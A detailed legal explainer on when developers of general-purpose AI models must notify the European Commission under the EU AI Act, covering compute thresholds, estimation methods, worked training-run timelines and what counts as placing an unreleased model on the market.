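# EU AI Act notification duties for general-purpose AI models that are trained but never released

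## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to supervise the companies that supply these models.

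The duty to notify the Commission applies much earlier than the other duties in Chapter V. Under Article 52, a provider must give notice within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training computation, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that companies should estimate this amount before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The notice can therefore fall due before the model exists. Most of the other duties presuppose a model that has reached customers or soon will. So does the term "provider", because under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market under its own name.

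A model that is never released fits badly into this scheme. Its developer may have notified the Commission while planning the training run, then abandoned the model, stored it or kept it for its own staff. No article expressly covers that case. Whether the developer had to notify at all, and what happens to the notification afterwards, depends on how one interprets provisions written mainly for marketed products.

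### Models and systems

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, a distinction that matters more for unreleased models than for released ones. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. In its answers to frequent questions, the European Commission relies on recital 97, under which a model becomes a system only once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The trained weights of a language model (the numbers adjusted during training) are therefore a model, while a coding assistant is a system even if only the company's own engineers can use it.

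In the current text of the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union, so a company that runs its own system in-house can come within the Act without selling anything. The position of the underlying model is less clear. In *All Governances Papers*, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, identifies the omission of "putting into service" for models as a possible ground for arguing that purely internal use of a model falls outside the Act.

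Under Recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. This narrows the gap, but a recital carries less legal weight than an article.

### The two tiers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, but sets no numerical threshold. In the Guidelines, the Commission looks for training compute above 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training) and the ability to generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute.

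The figure of 10^23 FLOP is only an indicator. One of the European Commission's examples is a model trained with ten times that amount, 10^24 FLOP, that can only transcribe speech. It is not a general-purpose model because it does one narrow task. A model below the figure can qualify if it is unusually general.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. The Act itself sets the threshold for this tier in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure, has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies, but it must supply the evidence, and in the Commission's view its duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. The Commission can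 also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The standard for "most advanced" shifts as better models appear, and the European Commission can change the 10^25 compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Its undated fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

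The European Commission summarises each tier's duties as follows. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build systems on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

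The two lists differ in how closely they depend on release. In the Guidelines, the European Commission ties the technical documentation and the training summary to models that a provider places on the market, but it expects risk assessment under Article 55 to continue through the model's whole lifecycle, which it reads as beginning with the large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this early start because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its marketing and use. Duties for a systemic-risk model can therefore begin before release. However, even these early duties fall on a "provider", and a company that never markets its model may never become one.

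### Which texts carry the most weight

The AI Act's articles are legally binding, while the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede them, give the legislators' reasons. Under the settled case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a recital can help to interpret an unclear article but cannot override a clear one. Two of the more useful passages on unreleased models are recitals, so this limit applies to them. Recital 97 covers a provider's use of its own model, and recital 112 covers companies' ability to foresee, before training ends, whether a model will meet the threshold.

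The European Commission states in its Guidelines that they do not bind providers and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it also states that it will base its enforcement on them, and it alone enforces Chapter V. A company that prefers another reading must therefore either persuade the Commission or be ready to defend its view in court.

The Commission's question-and-answer pages are less reliable, at least on fine points, because they paraphrase the law for a general audience. In a page of answers about the Guidelines, the Commission writes that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk", but further down the page it describes the duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that trains a very large model with no plan to release it fits only the first description.

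The European Commission's earlier answers can also differ from its later guidance. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) contains an exception for purely internal use that expressly excludes systemic-risk models. The list of market-placement examples in its 2025 Guidelines mentions internal use but does not distinguish systemic-risk models from other general-purpose models. It would be unwise to rest a legal conclusion on either document alone.

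Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. According to the Commission, the Code helps a company show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. The Commission does not list Article 52, which contains the notification duty, so signing the Code does not replace the notification. A company that declines to sign has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them.

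### Dates, and the amendments of July 2026

Three dates govern Chapter V, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets them out together:

- From 2 August 2025, the duties of providers apply, including notification.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce those duties, with fines among its powers.
- By 2 August 2027, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

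During the year between the first two dates, the AI Office relied on cooperation. The European Commission offered patience to companies that could not yet fully carry out the more complex duties, but it called the notification straightforward and expected it "without any further delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models. It still describes technical dialogue with companies as its first choice, with the formal powers in reserve, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

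The extra time until 2027 applies only to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A model that finished training that spring but was still unreleased on 2 August does not qualify on its own. However, the European Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model. A version released today under a new name may therefore still get the later deadline if an earlier version from that run was on the market in time.

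In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify how the rules apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it was published as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July. It entered into force three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office.

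The Omnibus changed very little that is relevant to these questions. The European Commission's online edition of the Act labels any passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and its *Article 51*, *Article 52* and *Article 53* pages have no such labels. The definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "putting into service" in Osborne Clarke's copy also have the same wording as in 2024. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version that reflects the Omnibus, still gives August 2025 as the starting date for the model duties and August 2027 for older models.

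*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, reports that the AI Office now has exclusive oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This may indirectly affect unreleased models, because a company that builds an in-house system on its own unreleased model could have one supervisor for both, to the extent that the Act applies to them.

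### Four ways for a model to stay unreleased

"Unreleased" covers several situations that the law treats differently, and one model can pass through more than one of them. For example, a company might test a model with a few outsiders, cancel the launch and keep using the model in-house.

In an aborted run, the developer stops training partway, perhaps because the results are disappointing or because it needs the chips for another project. Suppose it planned to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 6 × 10^24, a fifth of the planned amount. The compute it used never crossed the threshold, but its forecast did, and on the Commission's reading the forecast is enough to start the two-week notification period.

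A shelved model is one whose developer finished training it and then cancelled its release. If the training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, that remains true whatever the developer later decides. Nobody outside the company has received the model, but the weights still exist. The company could still release the model or train it further, and the weights could be stolen.

Internal use means that the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write software or to produce training data for a successor. The Commission counts this as placing the model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

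Limited access means that selected outsiders, such as early customers, hired safety testers or a government institute, can use the model but the public cannot. The Act's definition of market supply requires a commercial activity but no payment. In the European Commission's examples, it is enough to make a model available on the Union market through a programming interface or to copy it onto a customer's own infrastructure, and none of the examples sets a minimum number of recipients. A private preview for one European business customer therefore looks much closer to market placement than a confidential test by researchers under contract to the developer.

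## When a developer must notify the Commission

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). The provider must do so "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the requirement "is met" or "it becomes known that it will be met".

Lawyers can dispute whether a developer that never intends to market its model is a "provider". For a developer that trains a model to sell in the EU, the open questions are which event starts the two-week notification period and how to count the model's compute before the model exists.

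### The two triggers

On its face, Article 52(1) requires notification when a model has high-impact capabilities, which nobody can measure before training. The European Commission therefore ties the duty to the criteria for presuming that a model has such capabilities. Unless it adopts a delegated act with further criteria, it recognises only two. One is the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The other applies when a company modifies another provider's systemic-risk model using a large amount of additional compute. In its answers about the Guidelines, the Commission explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

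This reading makes the duty narrower than the article's wording. Suppose a laboratory trains an unusually efficient model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it matches the best models available. The model has high-impact capabilities in the ordinary sense, yet under the Guidelines its developer need not notify the Commission. The Commission would have to learn of the model some other way and designate it. The advantage for companies is that they can tell exactly when training passes a compute threshold, whereas a finding about capabilities depends on which tests someone runs and when.

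The first trigger, "is met", occurs when the model's cumulative training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations. The second occurs when the developer knows that it will pass that threshold. Large training runs last for weeks or months, so the second trigger nearly always comes first.

### Knowing before training

*Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, gives the legislators' reason for the second trigger. Training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a provider can know before training ends whether the model will meet the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which systemic-risk models are coming to the market and lets providers start talking to the office sooner. The legislators considered this especially important for open-source models, because compliance may be harder after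 release.

The European Commission relies on this recital when it tells providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate passes the 10^25 threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within the two weeks. If not, it should track the compute it has used and expects to use, during training and throughout the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

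A developer may have to notify the Commission because its training plans change. It might plan for 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decide halfway through to train on twice as much data. It then knows that the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the two-week notification period starts with that decision, even if the count will not cross the threshold for another month. The provider's later work on the model adds to the same total, so fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behaviour) can take the model over the threshold long after pre-training ended below it.

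*EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the Guidelines with the Commission's consultation working paper. The working paper did not cover notification in detail, but the final text states explicitly that notice may be due before training is complete, and so before the model reaches the market. Orrick also notes that the Commission had promised to clarify how providers' duties apply during development, but that the Guidelines contain no significant explanation of this.

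Under the Commission's standard, a provider may have to give notice before training ends if it "can reasonably foresee" that the requirement is "reasonably likely to be met". The word "can" makes the test what a competent developer with the same plans could work out, so a company does not escape the duty by declining to do the calculation.

The "reasonably likely" standard in the Commission's guidelines is harder to reconcile with Article 52(1), whose second trigger requires knowledge, not just a likelihood, that the model *will* meet the requirement. The Commission's best argument is that no developer is ever certain a run will reach its planned size, because hardware fails, money runs out and training sometimes goes wrong beyond repair. If the second trigger required certainty, it would hardly ever apply before the first and would serve almost no purpose. A company could answer that non-binding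 guidelines cannot widen a duty that carries fines.

This disagreement makes little difference when a developer has funded and scheduled a training run planned at several times the threshold, since the developer knows, in the everyday sense, that the run will cross it. It matters when the planned compute is close to 10^25 FLOP or when the developer may well cut the run short. The Commission has not given a percentage for "reasonably likely".

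### The two weeks

A developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most. Recital 112 mentions only the two-week limit, but the article is the binding text. A developer that has its figure and method written down on the first day has no obvious reason to wait until the fourteenth. One that is still determining the model's size, or collecting usage data from several data centres, has a better reason to wait.

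The Guidelines do not name a single event that starts the notification period. The European Commission tells providers what to do "following this estimation", which suggests that the period begins when the provider estimates its training compute. The Commission's test of what a provider can foresee points to an earlier date if the provider already had every figure it needed but had not multiplied them. The natural date is then when the developer allocated the compute, provided that it did so for a particular model. A two-year lease on a data centre is not enough by itself, because it does not establish which models the tenant will train there.

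A developer that plans from the outset to take a training run past the compute threshold could not plausibly claim that it learned the run would cross the threshold only after training began, because the Commission expects developers to have estimated the compute by then. Notice would therefore be due no later than 14 days after training starts. A company that settled its plan and its compute three months before training would have to notify by about eleven weeks before training began.

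The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer had until 16 August to notify the Commission if, on 2 August, it had already trained a model covered by the duty, was training one or was planning to, and intended to market it later.

The European Commission writes in its answers on general-purpose models that it expects the AI Office's discussions with providers of systemic-risk models to start early in development. It cites the notification duty as consistent with this.

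### What counts towards the threshold

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, which the European Commission quotes in the annex to its Guidelines, explains that this includes activities and methods meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission says a provider should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Compute used for anything that directly changes the model's parameters always counts.

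The recital counts compute used "prior to deployment", so if a developer never deploys its model, every further round of training adds to the count. A company that releases its model might argue that training after release falls outside the recital, although the Commission expects it to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for use in training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it discarded. The Commission's example is a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. The developer counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

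This rule can decide whether a developer must notify the Commission. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Training it takes about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 1.5 trillion are private synthetic data, which the developer selected from 15 trillion generated by another model of the same size. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so generating all 15 trillion adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer could count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 8.1 × 10^24 and no notice would be due.

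Weights that a developer takes over from an earlier model bring their compute with them. This applies if it merges several models into one, averages their weights or uses old weights as the starting point for a new run. On the other side, the Commission lists compute that a provider need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data;
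- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour);
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the developer discards;
- training the parent model in distillation, the technique of training one model to imitate another;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during fine-tuning;
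- repeating intermediate calculations in order to save memory.

Rejected samples count if they came from a batch that supplied training data, but an entire failed experiment does not. Distillation leaves the largest gap in the count. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model and a tenth of that to train a smaller model to imitate it, the smaller model's total would exclude the parent's training. The parent's own total would still be well above the threshold, even if the developer built it only to train the smaller model and never planned to sell it.

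### Two methods of estimation

Providers may use any method, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips. It multiplies the number of chips N by the time L for which they run, in seconds, by the peak number of operations H that one chip can perform per second, and by the average share U of that peak which the chips achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

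The architecture-based method starts from the model. For large language models of the common transformer type, the Commission gives an approximation in which P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Of the six operations per parameter and token, about two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission states the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, it makes sense to use the number of active parameters for P, because the threshold concerns operations the chips perform.

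The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer therefore cannot lower its total by training with less precise numbers, even though each operation then takes fewer computing resources.

Before a run, a developer usually knows the size of its model and data set well but can only guess at utilisation, which drops when chips break down or wait for each other. Afterwards, its usage logs may be the better record of the compute used. The two formulas also cover different work, because 6 × P × D for the main run leaves out the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, which the developer has to add.

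The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, it is within 30% of the true total, measured as a share of the reported figure. A reported 3.6 × 10^25 could therefore mean a true total between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, all above the 10^25 threshold. The margin leaves doubt about whether a model crosses the threshold only when the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. In that range, the Guidelines point to the estimate itself as the deciding figure. A careful estimate of 9 × 10^24 does not trigger a notice, even though the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25, but the developer must then watch the count closely.

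At this stage the Commission relies on the developer's own calculation of training compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises an open letter from the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute use. Outsiders can sometimes check a released model's compute figure against its published size and training data, but they would normally have no such information about an aborted run.

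### What the notice must contain

Article 52(1) requires the notification to include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". The European Commission applies this rule to both triggers, although "has been met" fits a forecast badly. The Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. If precise information was not available, the description must also cover the approximations used.

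Providers should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty of the estimate. If a training run ends early, these records may be the only evidence of what the provider expected and when.

The Commission introduces this short list with "in particular", so it may not be exhaustive, but it does not include a release date, the intended customers or whether the provider will release the model at all. The AI Office would learn the size of a planned model from a notice limited to the listed items, but little about whether anyone will ever be able to use it. If the provider also tries to rebut the presumption, its evidence about the model's capabilities can only be a forecast at this stage.

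Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's page on the Guidelines. An authorised representative can submit it on the provider's behalf.

### Whether the threshold has changed

Every calculation so far depends on the figure of 10^25. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, including this one, when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art.

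Governments have pressed for a change to the threshold since before the duty applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September.

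By February 2026, the review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

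The European Commission's online edition of the Act, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in Article 51(2). In answers updated a week earlier, the Commission wrote that the Act "currently presumes" high-impact capabilities above that threshold. A developer planning a run has to use that number. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, for example, a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be large enough to require a notice.

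### A run from planning to completion

A run of that size shows how the dates fall. Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, which it intends to sell in the EU. The architecture-based formula gives:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold, before any fine-tuning. The figure is not extreme by today's standards. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights anyone can download.

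The developer has 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is about the Commission's figure for an H100, and expects 40% utilisation. The chips together perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second, or 5.5 × 10^23 per day. At that rate, total compute passes 10^25 FLOP a little over 18 days after the start, and the run ends at about day 66. The hardware-based formula, applied to 16,000 chips for 66 days, again gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

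Ten days before training starts, the developer allocates the chips to this model. It has already settled the number of parameters and the amount of data, so it can foresee that the total number of operations will pass the threshold. The notice is therefore due two weeks later, on day 4 of training, when the chips have performed about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. If only the actual crossing counted, the notice would not be due until about day 32, four weeks later.

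A notice that follows the Guidelines could be very short. For example, a developer might report 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and explain that it multiplied six by the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. If it also planned to use 4 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, it would report a total of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and explain how it estimated the fine-tuning compute.

Slower progress does not move the deadline, because the developer would still know just as early that the run would cross the threshold. At 30% utilisation, the same run would cross it on about day 24 and end on about day 88. The deadline depends much more on when the developer allocates the chips. If the developer allocated them and completed its estimate only on the day training began, the notice would be due on day 14.

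### The same run, aborted

If the developer abandons the project on day 12 because the model is learning poorly, the chips will have performed about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two thirds of the threshold. The model will never have met the requirement, but on the Commission's reading the notice was still due on day 4.

The result depends on the date of the decision. In the table, day 0 is the start of training, and the last column shows the result if only actually crossing the threshold could trigger the duty.

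| Decision to abort | Compute spent | Position on the Commission's reading | If only an actual crossing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day −5 | none | nine days of the two weeks remain | no notice |
| Day 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | two days remain | no notice |
| Day 12 | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | notice was due on day 4 | no notice |
| Day 20 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | notice was due on day 4 | notice due by day 32 |

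The simplest case is the run stopped on day 20. Its training compute passed 10^25 floating-point operations on day 18, so the first trigger applies regardless of how the second is interpreted, and stopping the run two days later doesn't change that.

On day 12 the developer has a reasonable argument against the Commission. Nobody can know something false, so if the run never reached 10^25, nobody could have known that the requirement "will be met". The opening words of Article 52(1) lend some support, since they refer to a model that "meets" the condition, in the present tense.

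Under this argument, the developer could not know on day 4 whether the law already required a notice, because that would depend on whether training went well over the following fortnight. A regulator could act on a missed deadline only after the run had crossed the threshold, by which time the first trigger would apply anyway. The argument also does not fit recital 112, in which the legislators assume that a provider can know the answer before training ends. The Commission's approach, which judges the forecast by the information available at the time, is more workable and probably the better reading. However, the Court of Justice has not settled the point, and the phrase "reasonably likely" goes beyond what the Commission needs to win this case.

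The notice is meant to prepare the AI Office for a model that is coming to the market. When it fell due on day 4, everybody involved still expected this model to reach the market, so the reason for early notice applied, even though a developer might later call the notice pointless because the model was never released.

The two earliest decisions, on day −5 and day 2, differ from the others because the developer cancels while it still has time to notify. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines address this case. It makes more sense to read the duty as lapsing once the forecast no longer holds, because a notice has to demonstrate that the model meets or will meet the requirement, and a developer that has just cancelled the run cannot honestly demonstrate either. The duty could also be read as arising in full on the day of allocation, with the two weeks only giving the developer time to perform it.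 The start of training on day 0 makes no difference, because Article 52(1) attaches no consequence to it.

The developer still faces some risk under the requirement to notify "without delay". If its estimate and description were complete on the day it allocated compute, it could have sent them to the Commission that day, and by day 2 it had waited twelve days for no reason. The Commission could treat that delay as a breach in itself, but the case would be weak because the model no longer exists and, particularly, because the Act sets two weeks as the outer limit.

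The developer's plan can matter more than the amount of compute used. Suppose a second company runs the same chips for the same 12 days and also uses 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but intended from the beginning to stop there, perhaps to test a new design. It owes no notice because it never had reason to expect to use more, while the first company was already late. An investigator could not tell the two runs apart from the usage logs alone and would need budgets, schedules and internal messages from before the runs started.

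Many real plans fall between these two. A developer may reserve its chips for 66 days but plan to review the results on day 12 and continue only if they are good. Whether the run is then "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold depends on how often such reviews end a run. If the developer nearly always continues, it should notify the Commission by day 4. If it stops half of its runs at this review, the Guidelines are unclear, but a cautious developer would notify anyway because the notice takes little work.

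Stopping does not necessarily reset the count. If the developer later resumes from the weights saved on day 12, it starts at 6.6 × 10^24 and reaches the threshold after a little more than six further days on the same chips. The same applies if it uses those weights as the starting point for a model with another name. The count returns to zero only if the developer starts afresh, taking nothing from the failed run except what its engineers learned. In each case, a new plan to go past 10^25 gives the developer advance knowledge again from the day it makes the plan.

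## What counts as placing a model on the market

The developer in these calculations intended to sell its model in the EU, but most of its duties under Chapter V depend on whether it ever does so. Article 3(9) of the AI Act defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system or model on the Union market. Under Article 3(10), a company makes a model available when it supplies the model "for distribution or use" on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

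This wording comes from EU law on physical goods. The usual version also mentions supply for "consumption", as in the industry guidance from EDANA, a trade association for makers of nonwoven fabrics. The Guidelines refer companies to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook on product law, for the general meaning of these terms. A developer has placed its model on the market only if every part of the definition applies.

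### The parts of the definition

A developer can place a model on the market only once, by making it available for the first time. For goods, the Blue Guide applies this rule to each item, so a manufacturer places every washing machine on the market separately. The Guidelines apply it to the model as a whole, including all versions from the same pre-training run. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, trains a stronger version from the same weights, and cancels its launch in September. On the Commission's reading, the cancelled version belongs to a model that has been on the market since March. If the stronger version came from a new pre-training run, it would count as a separate, unreleased model.

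Under the Blue Guide, "supply" requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a finished product. The product does not have to change hands physically. Downloads fit this description easily. Access through an application programming interface (API) fits it less well, because the customer only exchanges text with the developer's servers and never receives the weights. However, Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, so it is enough that the customer can use the model. A data-centre operator that only stores the weights for the developer does not receive them for distribution or for its own use.

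The European Commission's Blue Guide lists cases in which a manufacturer has not yet placed a product on the market, such as when it keeps the product in its own stock, makes it in the EU for export, displays it at a trade fair or transfers a pre-production unit for testing. The weights of a shelved model stored on the developer's own servers are much like goods in stock.

Commercial activity means supplying goods in a business-related context. Whether a supply is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly the supplier makes such supplies and what it intends. Non-profit organisations can also engage in commercial activity. The 2022 edition of the Commission's Blue Guide may have widened the concept. According to the law firm Cooley's summary of the changes, *The new blue* (2022), the Commission removed earlier guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial.

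An AI company that gives away access to attract customers or collect feedback is acting commercially. A university group that publishes a model for other researchers has a stronger case that it is not acting commercially. A European Commission footnote to the Guidelines explains that several small models on an earlier reference list came from academic groups or research non-profits and served only research. The Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

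The words "on the Union market" refer to where the developer supplies the model, regardless of where the developer is based. An American laboratory that opens its API to customers in Belgium has placed its model on the Union market. A French laboratory has not done so if its only customer is in Japan and uses the model only there.

### The Commission's examples

The Guidelines give nine examples of market placement. Six describe ways of delivering the model itself:

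- a software library or package;
- an API;
- a public repository for download;
- a physical copy;
- a cloud computing service;
- a copy on the customer's own infrastructure.

Two more ways of placing a model on the market involve a finished product, either a web chatbot or a mobile app from an app store. The developer has placed the model on the market even if users never learn which model the product contains.

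The ninth example is a developer's internal use of a model for certain purposes. Unlike the others, it doesn't require anyone outside the company to receive anything.

The Commission calls for case-by-case assessment even when a situation resembles one of its nine examples. None of the examples involves outside testers, a cancelled launch or leaked weights, so whether those situations count as placing a model on the market depends on the definition itself.

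### When another company builds on the model

A developer often supplies its model to another company that builds a product on it. The Guidelines distinguish between customers inside and outside the Union market.

A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available to another company on the Union market. Suppose an American developer gives a software company in Madrid access in January, and the software company abandons its planned app in May. The developer placed its model on the market in January, even though no consumer ever used it. A developer that cancels its public launch may therefore already have placed the model on the market by giving one business customer access.

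If the software company is in Toronto, nothing happens under the Act in January. But if it launches its app in Spain in June, the European Commission considers the model placed on the Union market at that point. It also considers the American developer the model's provider, even if the developer has never dealt with anyone in the EU. The Commission reasons that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act.

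The developer can avoid this result by excluding the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distributing the model there, using it there, and integrating it into systems that other companies intend for the EU. If the Toronto company launches in Spain anyway, the Commission treats it as the model's provider. The company would then have to meet a provider's duties for a model it did not train, and it may lack much of the information it needs to do so.

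### A preview for a few partners

Suppose a developer gives a German bank three months of free API access to an unreleased model, and the bank uses it to find faults in its own software. The developer has almost certainly placed the model on the market, because it is supplying the model for use in the EU and hopes to win the bank's business. Calling the access a "preview" or requiring a confidentiality agreement doesn't change that.

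The developer's best argument would be that the bank is testing a pre-production unit, which the Blue Guide treats as still being in manufacture. That argument might work if the bank only ran trial tasks and reported the results. It is much weaker once the bank relies on the model to repair software that its customers use.

If all the partners are outside the EU and use the model only there, the developer has not supplied it on the Union market. This is also fairly certain, as long as no partner builds the model into a product for the EU.

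An American partner with an office in Dublin is harder to classify. The developer's contract may be with the parent company in the United States, but the test in Article 3(10) is where the developer supplies the model for use. If the partner's account lets engineers in Dublin work with the model, the better reading is that the developer has supplied it for use in the EU. The Guidelines do not discuss branch offices, so a developer that wants to stay off the Union market would be wise to restrict access by location, both in the contract and through technical controls.

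### Outside safety testers

Giving contracted safety testers access to a model probably does not count as placing it on the market, even if the testers work in the EU. The deciding question is whether the developer supplies the model "for distribution or use". Contracted testers examine the model on the developer's behalf, report what they find, and gain nothing from the model except the test results. This closely resembles the pre-production testing described in the Blue Guide.

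The same reasoning applies to a public body that tests a model for its own purposes. Although it is not the developer's contractor, it does not use the model as a customer would. This changes if testers may keep using the model for their ordinary work, perhaps as a reward for taking part, because they then have much the same access as the German bank.

This answer is less certain than it was before September 2026. MLex (2026) reported in a comment article that the Commission thinks internal use of a model, including testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. The Commission intends to assess each incident separately. Its remark concerned the companies' own tests, but if those can count, a developer can hardly be sure that outsiders' tests never do.

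### A release everywhere except the EU

If a developer sells API access in the United States and Japan, blocks European users and forbids its customers to build the model into products for the EU, it has not placed the model on the Union market, because the term covers only supply on that market. The Guidelines directly support this conclusion, making it about as certain as non-binding guidance can.

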